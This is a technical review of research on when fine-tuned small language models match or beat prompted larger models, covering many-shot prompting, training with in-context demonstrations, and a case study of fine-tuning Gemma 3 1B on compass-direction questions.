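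Fine-tuning does not always win on classification. In *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B beat a much smaller fine-tuned BERT by 1% at sorting software requirements into functional and non-functional ones. Llama's prompt included 10 to 20 well-chosen demonstrations that were similar to the requirement being classified.

### An 8-billion-parameter model against 31 and 35 billion

*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, September 2026) is closer to the choice people face now. Hossain and Karmaker gave models two accounts of the same event or topic, such as two news reports or two reviews of a paper. The model had to copy out the pairs of clauses that agree, the pairs that contradict each other, and the clauses with no counterpart in the other account. For example, "The bill passed the Senate with bipartisan support" overlaps with "The Senate approved the bill with votes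 from both parties".

Hossain and Karmaker trained Qwen3 8B with LoRA separately for each type of clause, using between 10% and 100% of the 16,916 pairs of accounts in the training set. A quarter of the data, about 4,229 pairs, was enough to rival Qwen3.6 35B. That is more than the few hundred examples most of the classification tasks needed, and each example is long, with about 33 sentences per account.

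The table gives F1 scores in percent. A prediction counts as correct if its wording is close enough to the reference clause. For the prompted models, each score is the best from three prompt styles.

| Model | Training pairs | Overlap | Conflict | Unique to A | Unique to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 0 | 40.7 | 22.7 | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 4,229 | 57.8 | 47.9 | 78–80 | 78–80 |
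| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 16,916 | 60.0 | 50.8 | 79.3 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, fine-tuned | 16,916 | 50.2 | 34.0 | 75.7 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, prompted | 0 | 59.4 | 45.9 | 72.1 | 74.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, prompted | 0 | 61.3 | 48.6 | 75.6 | 76.8 |

The number of training pairs a small model needs to overtake Gemma 4 31B, the best prompted model, differs by column. For unique clauses, it is below 4,229, and with all the data even the 0.6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed Gemma. For conflicts, it is between 4,229 and 16,916. For overlaps, the full training set was not enough. Finding overlaps and conflicts requires searching both texts and matching clauses that may share few words. The small models improved a lot on these two tasks but remained further from a perfect score than on unique clauses.

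The labels came from language models. GPT-4.1 mini and Mistral Medium 3.5 proposed the overlapping and conflicting pairs, and three models voted on them. A fine-tuned model could therefore score well by learning patterns in these models' output, such as how much of a sentence they copy. As a check, one person annotated 100 pairs of accounts from scratch. Scored against that person's labels, Gemma led 75.8 to 71.1 on overlap, and the two models were level on conflict. The machine labels gave almost the same result for those 100 pairs, so they do not seem to give the fine-tuned model an unfair advantage.

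The advantage depended on the subject matter. When Hossain and Karmaker left peer reviews out of the training data, Qwen3 8B lost 4.8 to 6.7 points on them. It fell behind Gemma, prompted without examples, on three of the four types of clause, though it had matched or beaten Gemma on all four when peer reviews were included. Leaving out either type of news lowered scores by less than two points.

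Small models have also overtaken 2026 frontier models on narrow tasks. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) reports that a fine-tuned half-billion-parameter model scored 0.83 at extracting relations from text, while GPT-5.4 without demonstrations scored 0.69. In *OraclePhys* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 4,000 program-labelled structures scored 0.30 higher than Claude Opus 4.8, which was given 32 worked examples.

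### Where training did not make up for scale

The broadest older comparison is *LoRA Land* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned ten models of roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters on each of 31 tasks and compared the resulting 310 models with GPT-4. Of these, 224 beat GPT-4 on their task. The best fine-tuned model for each task averaged 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.661 for GPT-4. However, picking the best of ten models on the test data overstates the benefit of fine-tuning, and the average over all 310 was 0.688.

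GPT-4 was ahead on six tasks. It scored 0.829 on Python programming, against 0.433 for a small model, and 0.774 against 0.589 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects. The small models had trained on more than 75,000 examples for each of these two tasks, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the gaps. MMLU questions require facts that are mostly absent from the training questions. The programming training and test problems came from different sources, so that result partly measures how well training on one source transfers to another.

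On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the best fine-tuned model, by contrast, beat GPT-4 by 0.569 to 0.373. But Zhao and colleagues used short prompts with at most one demonstration and deliberately avoided asking for step-by-step reasoning, which is how large models do well on such problems. Weak prompting probably explains other large gaps too. On naming the topics of Reuters articles, GPT-4 scored 0.014 and the fine-tuned model 0.479. GPT-4 could surely tell what a news article was about, but it had not learned which topic labels the dataset uses or how it writes them.

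The training sets ranged from 635 to 560,000 examples, so the overall result says little about small ones. Only four tasks had fewer than 5,000:

| Task | Training examples | Best fine-tuned model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving pronouns (WNLI) | 635 | 0.873 | 0.930 |
| Sorting customer support calls | 1,245 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 3,370 | 0.915 | 0.947 |
| Same meaning or not (MRPC) | 3,668 | 0.887 | 0.777 |

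Fine-tuning won on one of these tasks, tied on one and lost on two, although the loss on WNLI was by four items out of 71. Its wins were mostly on tasks with more data. But Zhao and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of training examples and the gain, and the nature of the task seemed to matter more.

*Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder kind of output with little data. The models read a description of a situation and wrote it in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. A PDDL file lists each action's preconditions and effects. For example, a robot can move from one place to another only if it is in the first and the two are connected, and afterwards it is in the second. The descriptions left these conditions out, so the models had to infer them.

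They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on 601 synthetic examples and tested them on 101 new situations. Before training, neither model produced a single valid file. Here are the results in percent, without any attempts at correction:

| Model | Valid files | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 52.5 | 31.5 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned | 48.5 | 39.9 | 40.6 |
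| GPT-4o mini, instruction only | 48.5 | 34.9 | 38.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instruction only | 45.5 | 37.4 | 38.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two demonstrations | 78.2 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

After fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter model only matched GPT-4o mini on the share of files that were valid, and was slightly ahead on their content. The 70-billion-parameter model gained more than the 8-billion-parameter one on content but less on validity, so Hu, Chen and colleagues' conclusion that larger models benefit more from fine-tuning holds only for content. Invalid files appear to count as zero in the F1 scores. If so, the average F1 for preconditions among valid files alone would be about 82% for the larger Llama and 60% for the smaller. This suggests that 601 examples taught both models the syntax, but the smaller one was much worse at identifying what an action requires.

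Two demonstrations improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet by more than the difference between it and either fine-tuned model. But GPT-4o mini got worse with the same two, producing 40.6% valid files. The number of examples a small model needs to overtake a prompted one can therefore vary greatly with the choice of prompted model and prompt.

### Which tasks have an early break-even point?

A small model is most likely to break even with few examples when the input contains the information needed for the answer and the examples mainly teach conventions, such as which labels to use or which words to copy. This is true of most of the sorting tasks and of extracting unique clauses. The model needs more examples, or never breaks even, when it has to supply facts it lacks or draw inferences it is bad at, as on MMLU and BoolQ. This allows a rough guess, but the number of examples needed can still differ tenfold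 between two sorting tasks.

Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, looked for a measurement that would predict how much fine-tuning data a task needs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50 to 5,000 examples for each of 30 tasks, mostly classification and question answering. On some tasks, 50 examples gave most of the improvement, while on others the score hardly moved until many more were used. Scores on most tasks levelled off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples. The model's accuracy before fine-tuning did not predict how much data a task would need.

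A better predictor was whether training on different examples would change the model's weights in the same direction. Each example's gradient gives this direction. Je and Raffel calculated the gradients for 32 labelled examples from the 10% on which the model was least confident, then computed the cosine similarity between every pair. If the gradients point in similar directions, learning one example also helps with the others. The median similarity had a rank correlation of 0.675 with how quickly the model learned the task. It was a much weaker predictor when the examples were chosen at random.

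They express learning speed as a number $E$ between 0 and 1, the area under the curve of improvement against the number of examples on a logarithmic scale. Their approximation of the curve is

$$f(x) = x^{p}, \qquad p = \frac{1-E}{E}$$

where $x$ runs from 0 to 1 along that scale and $f$ is the share of the possible improvement achieved so far. Suppose a small model scores 60 before training and could reach 90, and a larger prompted model scores 84. The small model breaks even after 80% of its possible improvement. If the scale runs from 1 to 5,000 examples, that takes about 33 examples for a task with $E = 0.8$ and about 910 for one with $E = 0.5$. If a better prompt raises the larger model's score to 88.5, the numbers become roughly 1,000 and 3,300.

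The predictions of $E$ were off by 0.086 on average. In a simulated labelling project that aimed for 90% of the possible improvement, relying on these predictions wasted about 700 labels per task, while labelling 5,000 examples every time wasted 2,600. The user needs access to the model's weights and has to refit the formula that converts similarity into $E$ for each model family.

The method also assumes that the small model can reach the target. On MMLU and on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, performance was still below about 75% of human level after 10,000 examples. For such tasks, the curve levels off at a lower score than the formula assumes, and if the prompted model scores higher than that, there is no break-even point.

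## Can longer prompts, or training on such prompts, do better than fine-tuning alone?

A current prompt can hold an entire small training set, so someone with 2,000 labelled examples could put them all in the prompt and skip training. For classification tasks, this has worked about as well as fine-tuning the same model. On harder tasks, the gains from adding examples usually end much sooner. In the most thorough comparison so far, fine-tuning a model on prompts that contained examples did better than either method alone. However, two papers from 2026 report side effects of training with helpful material in the prompt.

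### Thousands of demonstrations

Many-shot prompting became practical in 2024, when context windows grew long enough. That year, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues showed that Gemini 1.5 did better at both classification and text generation with many demonstrations than with a few. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests on open models and compares the results with fine-tuning. The tests used Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and versions of Llama 2 7B with windows of up to 80,000 tokens, on five classification datasets with 6 to 151 labels.

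For the Llama version with the longest context window, going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points, and accuracy kept rising past 2,000 demonstrations. On BANKING77, this model reached 88.1% with randomly chosen demonstrations, while fine-tuned BERT had reached 90.0% with 30 examples per label. Bertsch and colleagues tested on only 250 messages, so the difference is within the margin of error, but the long prompt gave a much larger model no visible advantage over an old fine-tuned classifier.

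With few examples, in-context learning (ICL) generally beat LoRA fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B itself. On most datasets, LoRA never matched the longest prompts, even with additional data. Full fine-tuning did best on most datasets, but only with far more examples than a prompt could hold. On Clinic-150, which has 151 labels, neither kind of fine-tuning beat ICL with the same number of examples.

The way Bertsch and colleagues set up fine-tuning probably held it back on datasets with many labels. They gave the model a new output layer with one set of weights per label, copied from the weights for the first token of the label's name. Labels that share a first token therefore start with identical weights, and the model has to learn to tell them apart from the examples. In ordinary SFT, the model writes out the label, so it can also use what it already knows about the rest of the name.

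Bertsch and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000 if the accuracy is similar, because the prompt makes every query slower and more expensive, even when it is cached.

### Looking up similar examples

A long prompt could help because the model infers a better general rule from all the demonstrations together, or because it might be more likely to find one that resembles the new message. Normally, all the earlier demonstrations influence how a model processes each later one. To separate the two explanations, Bertsch and colleagues limited this influence to a few neighbouring blocks of demonstrations and the first block of the prompt, while the new message could still draw on the whole prompt. On BANKING77, blocks of 50 demonstrations were enough to recover 95% of the normal accuracy, which suggests that the model mostly finds similar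 messages and reuses their labels.

If so, using a search program to choose demonstrations could provide much of the same benefit. Selecting them by keyword search improved accuracy on BANKING77 by 51.5 points when the prompt held one demonstration, but by only 4.9 points when it held 1,500. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on BANKING77 levelled off at 50 to 70 demonstrations per label, or 3,850 to 5,390 in total, yet the paper's best selection method used only the 77 demonstrations most similar to the new message. At about 27 tokens per demonstration, that makes a prompt of roughly 2,000 tokens instead of 100,000 or more.

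*Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a compromise that keeps most of the saving from caching. The prompt combines a large random set of demonstrations, which stays the same and can be cached, with a few chosen for the current query.

The order of the examples in a long prompt can also greatly reduce accuracy. When Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 demonstrations from Clinic-150 by label, accuracy fell by 25.7 points. Random reordering had less effect as the prompt grew.

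### Where the gains stop

Stronger models need fewer demonstrations to reach their limit on easy tasks. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 demonstrations from Clinic-150. Accuracy soon levelled off, and at least part of the early gain came from the models no longer inventing labels.

Later tests on other tasks found limits well below the length of the context window:

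- In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 76% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, with 256 demonstrations and 73% with 512.
- *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) reports that translation into languages with little training data stopped improving after roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of demonstrations, although the limit was a million.
- In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), ICL went from 85.1% with eight examples to 89.3% with 16 and 89.6% with 32. Fine-tuning was still improving at 32.

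Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, offer a partial explanation. They sorted tasks by whether the model only has to find the most similar demonstrations or has to combine information from all of them. The best models did well on the first kind with up to 64,000 tokens, but many models got much worse on the second kind at only 16,000 tokens.

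Reasoning tasks behave differently because each demonstration includes a reasoning trace. A geometry demonstration can be about 30 times as long as one from BANKING77, so far fewer fit. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* tested up to 128 such demonstrations per prompt. Models that do not write out their own reasoning at length, including Llama 3.3 70B, gave unstable results and often got worse with more demonstrations. Reasoning models improved. Qwen3 14B's score on geometry problems rose from 66.2% with 16 demonstrations to 73.1% with 128, while it wrote 24% less reasoning.

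Choosing similar problems as demonstrations gave worse results here than choosing dissimilar ones, probably because similarly worded problems can need different methods. The order of the demonstrations also mattered more as their number grew, whereas in classification it matters less. Anyone using many-shot prompts for reasoning would therefore need to test several orders, which requires labelled examples and removes some of the convenience of not training.

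### Training on prompts with demonstrations

Lampinen and colleagues combined the two methods by having a prompted model write extra training sentences. It is also possible to put demonstrations directly into the training prompts. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, fine-tuned models on sequences of $K$ demonstrations followed by one more example, and gave the trained model $K$ demonstrations again when they tested it. The loss covers every answer in the sequence:

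$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{K+1} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{j-1}, y_{j-1}, x_j)$$

The first answer has no demonstrations before it, the second has one, and the last has $K$. With $K = 0$, the formula becomes ordinary SFT.

They compared this combination with ICL and plain fine-tuning on 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that were difficult for language models in 2022. One task is to decide whether a list of steps and turns leads back to the starting point. Most tasks have 250 examples, of which the researchers kept 100 for testing. They used Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, repeated each experiment five times, and gave the models no instructions. For ICL, they report the best result among prompts with 1 to 100 demonstrations. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The margin of error for the trained models is about two points.

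| Model | Examples available | ICL | Fine-tuning | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 30 | 37.2 | 27.3 | 55.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30 | 57.1 | 52.8 | 68.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 30 | 64.6 | 62.6 | 72.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30 | 72.8 | – | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | about 150 | 37.6 | 50.7 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | about 150 | 56.6 | 69.7 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | about 150 | 64.2 | 72.6 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 150 | 76.6 | – | – |

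Going from 30 to 150 examples did not improve ICL in the Gemma models. Fine-tuning alone did worse than ICL with 30 examples and better with 150, so the break-even point on the same model lies somewhere in between. Combining the two methods did better than either alone throughout. With 150 examples, the combination put the 2-billion-parameter model ahead of the prompted 27-billion-parameter one, and the 9-billion-parameter model about two points ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is roughly the margin of error.

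An earlier experiment makes the gain over ICL more credible. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) used ten examples for each BIG-Bench Hard task to build training prompts, each with one example as the question and the others as demonstrations. Training LoRA on these prompts raised average accuracy from 50.5% with ICL to 57.8%.

Results varied by task, and parity was the most favourable case. In this task, the model reads 20 binary digits and writes "even" or "odd" for each. Gemini 1.5 Pro got about 20% of the sequences right with 100 demonstrations, and Gemma 2 27B got less than 2% right with 300. Plain fine-tuning brought the Gemma model to 100% with about 100 examples, and the combination did so with about 30. Translation from English into Kurdish improved only slightly over ICL, and translation into English got slightly worse with either kind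 of training. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that the model already translated into English about as well as it could, and that training on a small set made it worse.

All the Gemma models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which explains some very low scores. On two-step arithmetic, even the 27-billion-parameter model averaged only about 5% over the combined training. The advantage over Gemini might well shrink or disappear if both models could write out their reasoning.

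### Choosing settings without a validation set

Fine-tuning requires choosing settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, and the number of epochs. These settings are hard to compare on a validation set when there are only 150 examples. If 30 are held out, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about seven points, which is more than the difference between many settings.

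Bornschein and colleagues used each example first as a test item and then as a training item, a method known as prequential evaluation. For one setting, it works as follows:

1. Put the examples in random order and start with the original model.
2. Take the next example, draw up to $K$ demonstrations at random from the ones before it, and record whether the model predicts the right answer.
3. Train on this example for $E$ steps, where $E$ is the number of epochs. Each step uses a new random draw of earlier examples as demonstrations.
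4. Go on to the next example with the updated model, and repeat until none are left.
5. Average the recorded results.

The model trains on each example only after being tested on it, so memorisation can't inflate the score. The researchers tried every combination of three learning rates and five epoch counts, which took 15 runs, whereas ordinary five-fold cross-validation would take 75. The best-scoring run also produces a model that has trained on all 150 examples and is ready to use.

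The average is useful for ranking settings but understates how good the final model is, because it includes predictions made after only a few examples. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the combination averaged 74.5% during these runs and scored 78.7% on the test set afterwards. The average also gives a setting that learns fast at first an advantage over one that ends up slightly better.

Choosing settings separately for each task helped plain fine-tuning a lot. With 150 examples, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 69.7% this way, compared with 60.2% using the best single setting for all tasks. The combination gained only one point from separate settings, and practically nothing with 30 examples. Someone using the combination could therefore start with the setting that worked best for this model size, a learning rate of 0.0002 and ten epochs, and probably lose little accuracy.

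Part of that contrast comes from the order of the training data. When the researchers shuffled all the data in the usual way, plain fine-tuning with a single setting reached 68.1% instead of 60.2%, while the combination's score hardly changed. The demonstrations in the combination repeat earlier examples at every step, which may stop the model from forgetting them.

### How much of the gain comes from the demonstrations?

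The comparison is uneven because each training step covers $K + 1$ answers in the combination but only one in plain fine-tuning. Bornschein and colleagues acknowledge that $K$ acts somewhat like a batch size. For plain fine-tuning, the best single setting at every model size was 15 epochs, the most they tried, so longer training might have improved it further.

On one task that requires choosing between two sentences, the 2-billion-parameter model averaged 1.4% with plain fine-tuning and 85.2% with the combination. Guessing would have given 50%, so the first model was probably failing to produce valid answers. On such a task, the demonstrations may mainly have taught the format, which an instruction or longer training could also have taught.

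LoRA narrowed the gap between plain fine-tuning and the combination but did not close it. With 30 examples, LoRA raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score under plain fine-tuning from 52.8% to 59.1%, while the combination with LoRA scored 67.6%. Most of the gain came from the first demonstration, and more than about five gave no further improvement. Because the prompts can stay short, the combination takes much less compute to run than many-shot prompting.

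### When the model ignores its demonstrations, or copies them

Suppose the bank's staff correct a wrong label and want the model to use the correction when a similar message arrives. With an ordinary model, they could put the corrected example in the prompt. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) found that a model fine-tuned on random demonstrations, as in the Gemma experiments, makes poor use of such an example. They trained four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation, and accuracy hardly changed when the demonstrations in the prompt were more similar to the text being translated. With a very similar example in the prompt, these models even did worse than models fine-tuned without demonstrations.

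Random demonstrations rarely help with the question that follows them, so training on them does little to teach the model to use them. Malu and colleagues observed that the model's answers depended less and less on the relevant demonstration during training. Models trained on the most similar demonstrations instead did use the context, but they did worse on inputs with no close match in the prompt and more often copied an answer that did not fit the question.

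Their remedy is to mix random and similar demonstrations in training. They give random demonstrations to a share $1 - p$ of the training prompts, the most similar demonstrations to $p/2$, and one similar demonstration among random ones to the other $p/2$. With $p = 0.4$, the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. They also insert a paraphrase of the question, with its correct answer, into some prompts. Models trained on this mixture did well whether or not the prompt contained a close match, and any $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5 worked. The same held for the task of turning questions into database queries. They used at most five demonstrations and did not test classification, so the bank would have to check whether the remedy works for its messages.

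If training on random demonstrations teaches a model to ignore them, the gain in the Gemma results may come largely from the training rather than from the demonstrations in the final prompt. Bornschein and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations separately for training and testing, but found no consistent pattern across tasks.

### Depending on the context

Helpful context during training can also leave a model with less knowledge of its own. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Every training question came with eight documents. All eight were about the question's subject in one version, four in another, and none in a third.

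Models trained with relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer. They did worse without documents, and documents that supported a wrong answer misled them more often. The drop without documents could have come from the change in prompt format, so the researchers also tested every model with eight irrelevant documents. The models trained on relevant documents still scored 3.7 to 7.5 points lower than those trained on irrelevant ones, depending on model size. If the prompt already makes the answer likely, the loss is low, so training does less to store the information in the weights.

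These were documents, not demonstrations. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested demonstrations only on artificial tasks, with models of at most 7.5 million parameters that they trained from scratch. In some prompts, all the demonstrations followed a wrong rule, such as leaving a binary digit unchanged when the task was to flip it. On operations with binary digits and character strings, models trained with more demonstrations were more likely to follow the wrong rule. On arithmetic modulo 10, the number of demonstrations made no difference. It is therefore unclear how much a model of several billion parameters would come to depend on the handful of demonstrations that Bornschein and colleagues used.

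Some dependence on the prompt is useful for knowledge that changes, such as the bank's price list, because the model should follow the current list over what it learned in training. But the software might leave the list out or insert last year's. A bank that fine-tunes with the list always in the prompt should test both failures before using the model. It could also include some training prompts without the list to teach the model to reply that the price is unavailable.

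## What does a 1-billion-parameter model learn from a few thousand synthetic questions?

A small model that scores well after fine-tuning may have learned a skill, or only a shortcut that works on questions like the ones it trained on. Researchers can find out which more easily when a program wrote the questions, because they can leave out one element at a time and see which answers go wrong. Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) did this with questions about compass directions in *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* They trained Gemma 3 1B, an open-weight model from Google, on about 4,500 of these questions. Its accuracy rose from 4% to 100%, while the best large model in their comparison scored 92%.

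### The lake and the island

The questions come from a benchmark that Cohn and Blackwell (2024) introduced in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*. Both also worked on the new experiment. Two of the benchmark's six templates produce questions like these:

- She is cycling north along the west shore of a lake. In which direction is the lake?
- She is cycling north along the west shore of the island. In which direction is the sea?

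From the west shore of a lake, the lake is to the east, but from the west shore of an island, the sea is to the west, because a lake lies inside its shore and the sea lies outside an island's. Questions about the two are worded almost identically but have opposite answers, and the direction of travel doesn't affect either answer.

Two more templates add that the cyclist turns round and heads back, which doesn't affect the answer. In the remaining two, she is at the side of a park with a bandstand in the middle, or at the side of a road. A program of a few lines could answer every question from all six templates correctly. It would find the direction that names the shore or side, then give that direction if the question asks about the sea and the opposite direction otherwise.

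Each template combines eight directions of travel, two sides for each, ten verbs from "walking" to "unicycling" and six subjects from "I am" to "they are". That makes 960 questions per template and 5,760 altogether. Since the verb and the subject never affect the answer, the benchmark contains 96 different problems, each in 60 wordings.

### From 4% to 100%

Gemma answered 4.38% of the questions correctly when given only an instruction. It reached 11.43% with 16 demonstrations and 20.00% with 400, which took up about 14,000 tokens. Full fine-tuning on a random 78% of the questions brought it to 100%, after five epochs on one consumer graphics card.

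Guessing among eight directions would give 12.5%, so the untrained model did worse than chance. About 72% of its wrong answers repeated a direction from the question, usually the first, which is always the direction of travel and never the right answer on this benchmark. According to Andreakis and colleagues, the 16 demonstrations mostly taught the model the answer format. With 400, it tended to give one answer too often. In one variant of the experiment it replied "south" to 3,380 of 4,800 questions, although the demonstrations contained every answer equally often.

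These figures are weak evidence against ICL in general. The prompt held at most 400 examples, while training used over ten times as many, and the researchers did not fine-tune the model on the same 400. Gemma 3 1B is also a poor candidate for prompting. It was one of the two worst of 32 models on *QSTRBench*, a broader test of reasoning about space and time (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026).

The perfect score after fine-tuning has a different weakness. On average, 47 of the 60 wordings of each problem were in the training set, so a model could score 100% by memorising one answer for each of the 96 problems and ignoring the verb and the subject. Andreakis and colleagues also list the whole benchmark as the test set for this run, which would include the training questions. That matters little by itself, because a model that gets all 5,760 questions right also gets the roughly 1,270 unseen ones right.

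Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues described this problem in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (2018), a paper on turning questions into database queries. The usual test sets contained new questions, but many of them needed a query that also appeared in training with different names filled in. A simple program that picked a known query and filled in the names did about as well as earlier systems on several datasets, though it could not produce a new kind of query. Older tests of spatial reasoning have the same flaw. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that in one compass task from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning exercises, 80.2% of the test items matched a training item once irrelevant sentences were removed.

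### Leaving parts of the benchmark out

To find out what the model had learned, Andreakis and colleagues trained it again on different parts of the benchmark and tested it on the parts they had left out. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column gives the original model's accuracy with 400 demonstrations from the same training questions.

| Left out of training, used for testing | Fine-tuned | 400 demonstrations |
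|---|---|---|
| Two verbs, "unicycling" and "perambulating" | 100.00 | 13.19 |
| One subject, "she is" | 100.00 | 9.79 |
| The road template | 100.00 | 4.69 |
| All questions with one particular answer, such as north | 93.89 | 6.53 |
| Both turning-round templates and the road template | 61.01 | 11.08 |
| Every template except the basic lake one | 58.73 | 12.79 |
| Two directions, north-east and south-west | 33.33 | 3.47 |

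New verbs and subjects did not lower the model's accuracy. The training questions repeated the same problem with many different verbs, and the answer never changed, so the model learned to ignore the verbs. McPheat, Kaur and Blackwell (2025) similarly found that, in a dataset of longer spatial puzzles called *DecompSR*, changes in wording affected a range of language models less than longer chains of reasoning or unfamiliar terms for the spatial relations did.

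The model trained only on the basic lake template learned the clearest shortcut. After 960 questions, it got about 98% right on the other lake template, the park and the road. It got 0% on both island templates because it always gave the opposite of the right answer. It had learned to reverse the direction of the shore, and none of its training questions showed an exception to this rule. To answer the island questions correctly, it needed to use what it knew about islands from pretraining, and it evidently did not.

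Yet the model had learned more than a list of answers. When the researchers removed every question whose answer was one particular direction from the training data, the model still gave that answer correctly in 676 of 720 cases. It most likely learned to give the opposite direction in general and already knew from pretraining that, say, north is the opposite of south. Andreakis and colleagues emphasise the 44 mistakes, all in the park template, as a sign of fragility, but the 676 correct answers seem at least as informative.

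Removing north-east and south-west lowered accuracy far more. On the island questions, the model repeated the direction of travel and got nothing right. On the others it got exactly half right, and in the rest it seems to have reversed the direction of travel instead of the direction of the shore. This test may have removed all four in-between directions from training, because someone walking along a north-east shore must be heading north-west or south-east, so every question with an in-between direction mentions either north-east or south-west. If neither word appeared anywhere in the training questions, the model learned its rule only from north, east, south and west, and could not extend it to the other four directions.

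The road results are harder to explain. The model scored 100% on the road after training on all five other templates, but only 13.96% after training on the basic lake, the park and the basic island. Andreakis and colleagues attribute the perfect score to the park template, which mentions a "side" as the road template does. But the model that scored 13.96% had also trained on the park. It had not trained on the two turning-round templates. Like the road questions ("which runs east to west"), these end in a clause that doesn't affect the answer, so the higher-scoring model may have learned from them to ignore such endings. The difference could also be due to chance, since each result comes from a single training run, and accuracy on reworded test items varied a lot from run to run in the OPT experiments by Mosbach and colleagues.

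Much larger models also rely too heavily on sentence structure. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models associate certain sentence patterns with certain subject areas, and that this persists through many rounds of instruction training.

### Training on general spatial puzzles

If the model could learn directions in general, training on questions about other spatial situations should help it with lakes and islands. Andreakis and colleagues tested this with StepGame (Shi, Zhang and Lipani, 2022), whose items describe the relative positions of several abstract objects and ask about two of them. An item may state that A is north of B and B is east of C, then ask where A is from C. Answering takes up to ten steps. Andreakis and colleagues used the version from *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) and kept only items that use compass directions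 and take one or two steps.

After this training, Gemma scored 9.01% on the compass benchmark when the loss covered the whole text and 14.43%, barely above guessing, when it covered only the answer. A second dataset, which lists what follows from every pair of compass relations, gave 1.74% and 7.22%.

StepGame has no shores and nothing equivalent to being inside or outside a boundary, so it doesn't contain the rule that the benchmark needs. The prompt format may also explain part of the failure. In later tests with a different training set, accuracy was 33.56% when the instruction and chat formatting appeared only in testing, and 81.16% when they appeared in training too. The researchers appear to have started matching the training and test prompts only after the StepGame runs.

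Training on the compass questions did not help with StepGame either. The models in the table scored between 12.73% and 14.85%, compared with 14.17% for the untrained model and 11.1% for guessing. Training on the list of paired relations raised the StepGame score to 18.43%, a small gain on a task that also requires combining relations.

### New vocabulary and over 100,000 examples

The paper's headline result comes from a dataset meant to avoid shared wording. Andreakis and colleagues wrote training questions with other subjects, verbs and places, such as Linda promenading along the border of a blue square, or a rover on the coastline of America. There were 16 pairs of a place and its surroundings. Combined with the directions, verbs and subjects, these gave 15,360 questions. The researchers then tested the model on the benchmark, looked at its mistakes and added similar sentences to the training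 set:

| Training set | Examples | Result on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Basic lake and island sentences in new words | 15,360 | 81.16% |
| With turning-round sentences | 92,160 | 100% on five templates, 0% on the park |
| With park sentences | 107,520 | 99.91%, with five road questions wrong |
| With road sentences | over 100,000 | 100% |

The benchmark served as a validation set, so a perfect score after several rounds of corrections shows that the model can learn all six templates from sentences with different words, but not how it would do on a seventh. The first version's score of 81.16% is a better guide to that. The park result is also a reason for caution, because after 92,160 examples the model got every park question wrong, although they follow the same rule as the lake questions. The earlier model, trained with only 960 lake questions, had done well on the park questions, presumably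 because it knew only one rule and did not have to recognise which of two applied.

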